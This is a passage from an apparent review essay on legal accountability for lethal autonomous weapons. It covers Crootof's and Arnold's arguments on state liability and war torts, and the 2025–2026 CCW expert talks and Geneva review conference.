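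Her survey of other law is long, and some of it, such as the principles on nuclear power in space, will rarely matter. But a few rules could affect how engineers design a weapon or when a state may use it:

- Under human rights law, there is growing agreement that a state's obligations apply wherever it has "effective control" over a place or person. A state that uses an armed robot for policing abroad may therefore have to respect a much stronger right to life than it would in battle.
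- Under the law of the sea, ships may cross another state's territorial waters only if their passage is "innocent", and collecting information that harms the coastal state's defence ends that right. An uncrewed warship might have to switch off some of its sensors.
- Under space law, a state is liable to other parties to the Outer Space Treaty for damage that its space objects cause. Crootof applies this to weapons in orbit, whether the damage is deliberate or due to a malfunction.

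Where the law has gaps, Crootof favours non-binding guidance, especially codes of conduct. Technical experts usually draft these codes, so the rules can be specific, and the experts can revise them as the technology changes. One institute, for example, had updated its guidelines on self-replicating nanotechnology six times. Crootof thinks flexible codes may be better than a treaty while people still know little about the benefits and risks. Codes can also become binding over time, as parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

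A code's obvious weakness is that nobody has to follow it. The United States has since promoted a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. According to an article published by Temple Law School, such declarations are gaining support, but a serious gap in criminal accountability remains. Crootof might answer that she never expected guidance to replace criminal law.

### The accountability gap

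Arnold and Crootof disagree about state liability for a machine that stops following orders. Arnold holds the state liable even if a system "disobeys", citing Article 7, which makes a state responsible for its organs when they exceed their authority. Crootof agrees that states will probably be liable under current law, but suggests that machines might one day become so autonomous that they resemble private actors, for whose conduct states are not automatically responsible.

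Arnold has the better conclusion but cites the wrong article for it. Article 7 covers organs and the persons or entities to which the law gives governmental authority, and a weapon is neither. She does not need Article 7, because launching a machine that may not follow instructions is already a decision by the state's own officials. The same reasoning also counts against Crootof's argument. A weapon would become a private actor only if states agreed to treat it as one, and a government accused of an atrocity would have an obvious interest in doing so. States have so far moved the other way. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

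Arnold observes that people who speak of an "accountability gap" usually mean that no individual can be held to account. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. Punishment is meant to deter future crimes and to let victims see a guilty party condemned, but compensation from a state may do neither.

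Prosecuting someone for an autonomous weapon's attack is difficult because war crimes require intent or recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that helping to cause an attack is not enough to make a commander or programmer guilty. A prosecutor must connect the crime to what that person intended, knew or recklessly ignored, which is harder when the weapon behaves unpredictably. In the book, Crootof expects national courts to find the operator responsible in some cases and the programmer or manufacturer in others. She wants countries to try different approaches at home and then adopt the successful ones internationally.

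Crootof (2016) soon went further in *War Torts*, which describes autonomous weapons sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that nobody can or should be held criminally liable in such cases. Instead, she proposes holding states responsible for these "war torts", much as companies pay for accidents under domestic law. This is fairer than convicting a blameless officer to have a culprit, but it does not give victims the condemnation that Human Rights Watch wants.

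Crootof's later article, also titled *War Torts* (2022), extends the argument to all weapons. Under existing law, nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however severe, and she proposes an international system to compensate them. She now shares Arnold's view that the problem is not specific to autonomous weapons, but not Arnold's confidence in the existing rules. The bus passengers' families would have a claim under her system. States have already accepted a similar liability for space objects, but civilian deaths in war are much more common than harm from falling satellites, so governments would have to pay much more.

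### The case for a treaty and the talks in Geneva

Campaigners want a treaty mainly to keep people in control of weapons. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the experts' group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Austria wants legal clarity and fears that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Crootof recommended something close to this, in the form of national experimentation.

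Russia argues that existing law already applies in full to weapons with AI, that such weapons may reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Russia and Austria set out these positions in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the UN's Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Türkiye also opposes using the experts' text as a step towards a binding treaty, and told the UN talks that the text's references to human control create no new legal standards. Crootof opposed a ban for a different reason, calling a successful ban unlikely and "possibly even detrimental" in *War Torts*.

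Russia's argument sounds like Arnold's, but she considered only the rules on state responsibility. The experts spent most of their effort on the separate question of whether states need new limits on the weapons themselves. Between 2024 and 2026 they met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

Their draft of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as restricting a weapon's targets, area, operating time and number of attacks. These restrictions would help the people who launch a weapon foresee what it will encounter, which would strengthen the reply Mayer reports, that people make the decision to kill. The draft also calls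 for a new legal review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets. It would oblige states to investigate incidents and hold individuals to account, but it has no provision for compensating victims, the problem that Arnold thought most serious in practice.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) nonetheless called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

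The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November, where the 128 parties had to decide what to do with the text. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

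*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is an account by a supporter of binding rules. A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Over the week, delegates weakened the wording to win over Russia and the United States, and by about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text no longer specified that the result would be binding. Russia still reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding its legal status.

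The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026) also judged the result minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The parties can still turn their instrument into a binding protocol, but any one of them can block it.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly is the most likely place, since it can decide by vote. In resolution 80/57, it had already noted the Secretary-General's call for a binding agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Leaving the CCW would remove the veto, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia and the United States could stay out.
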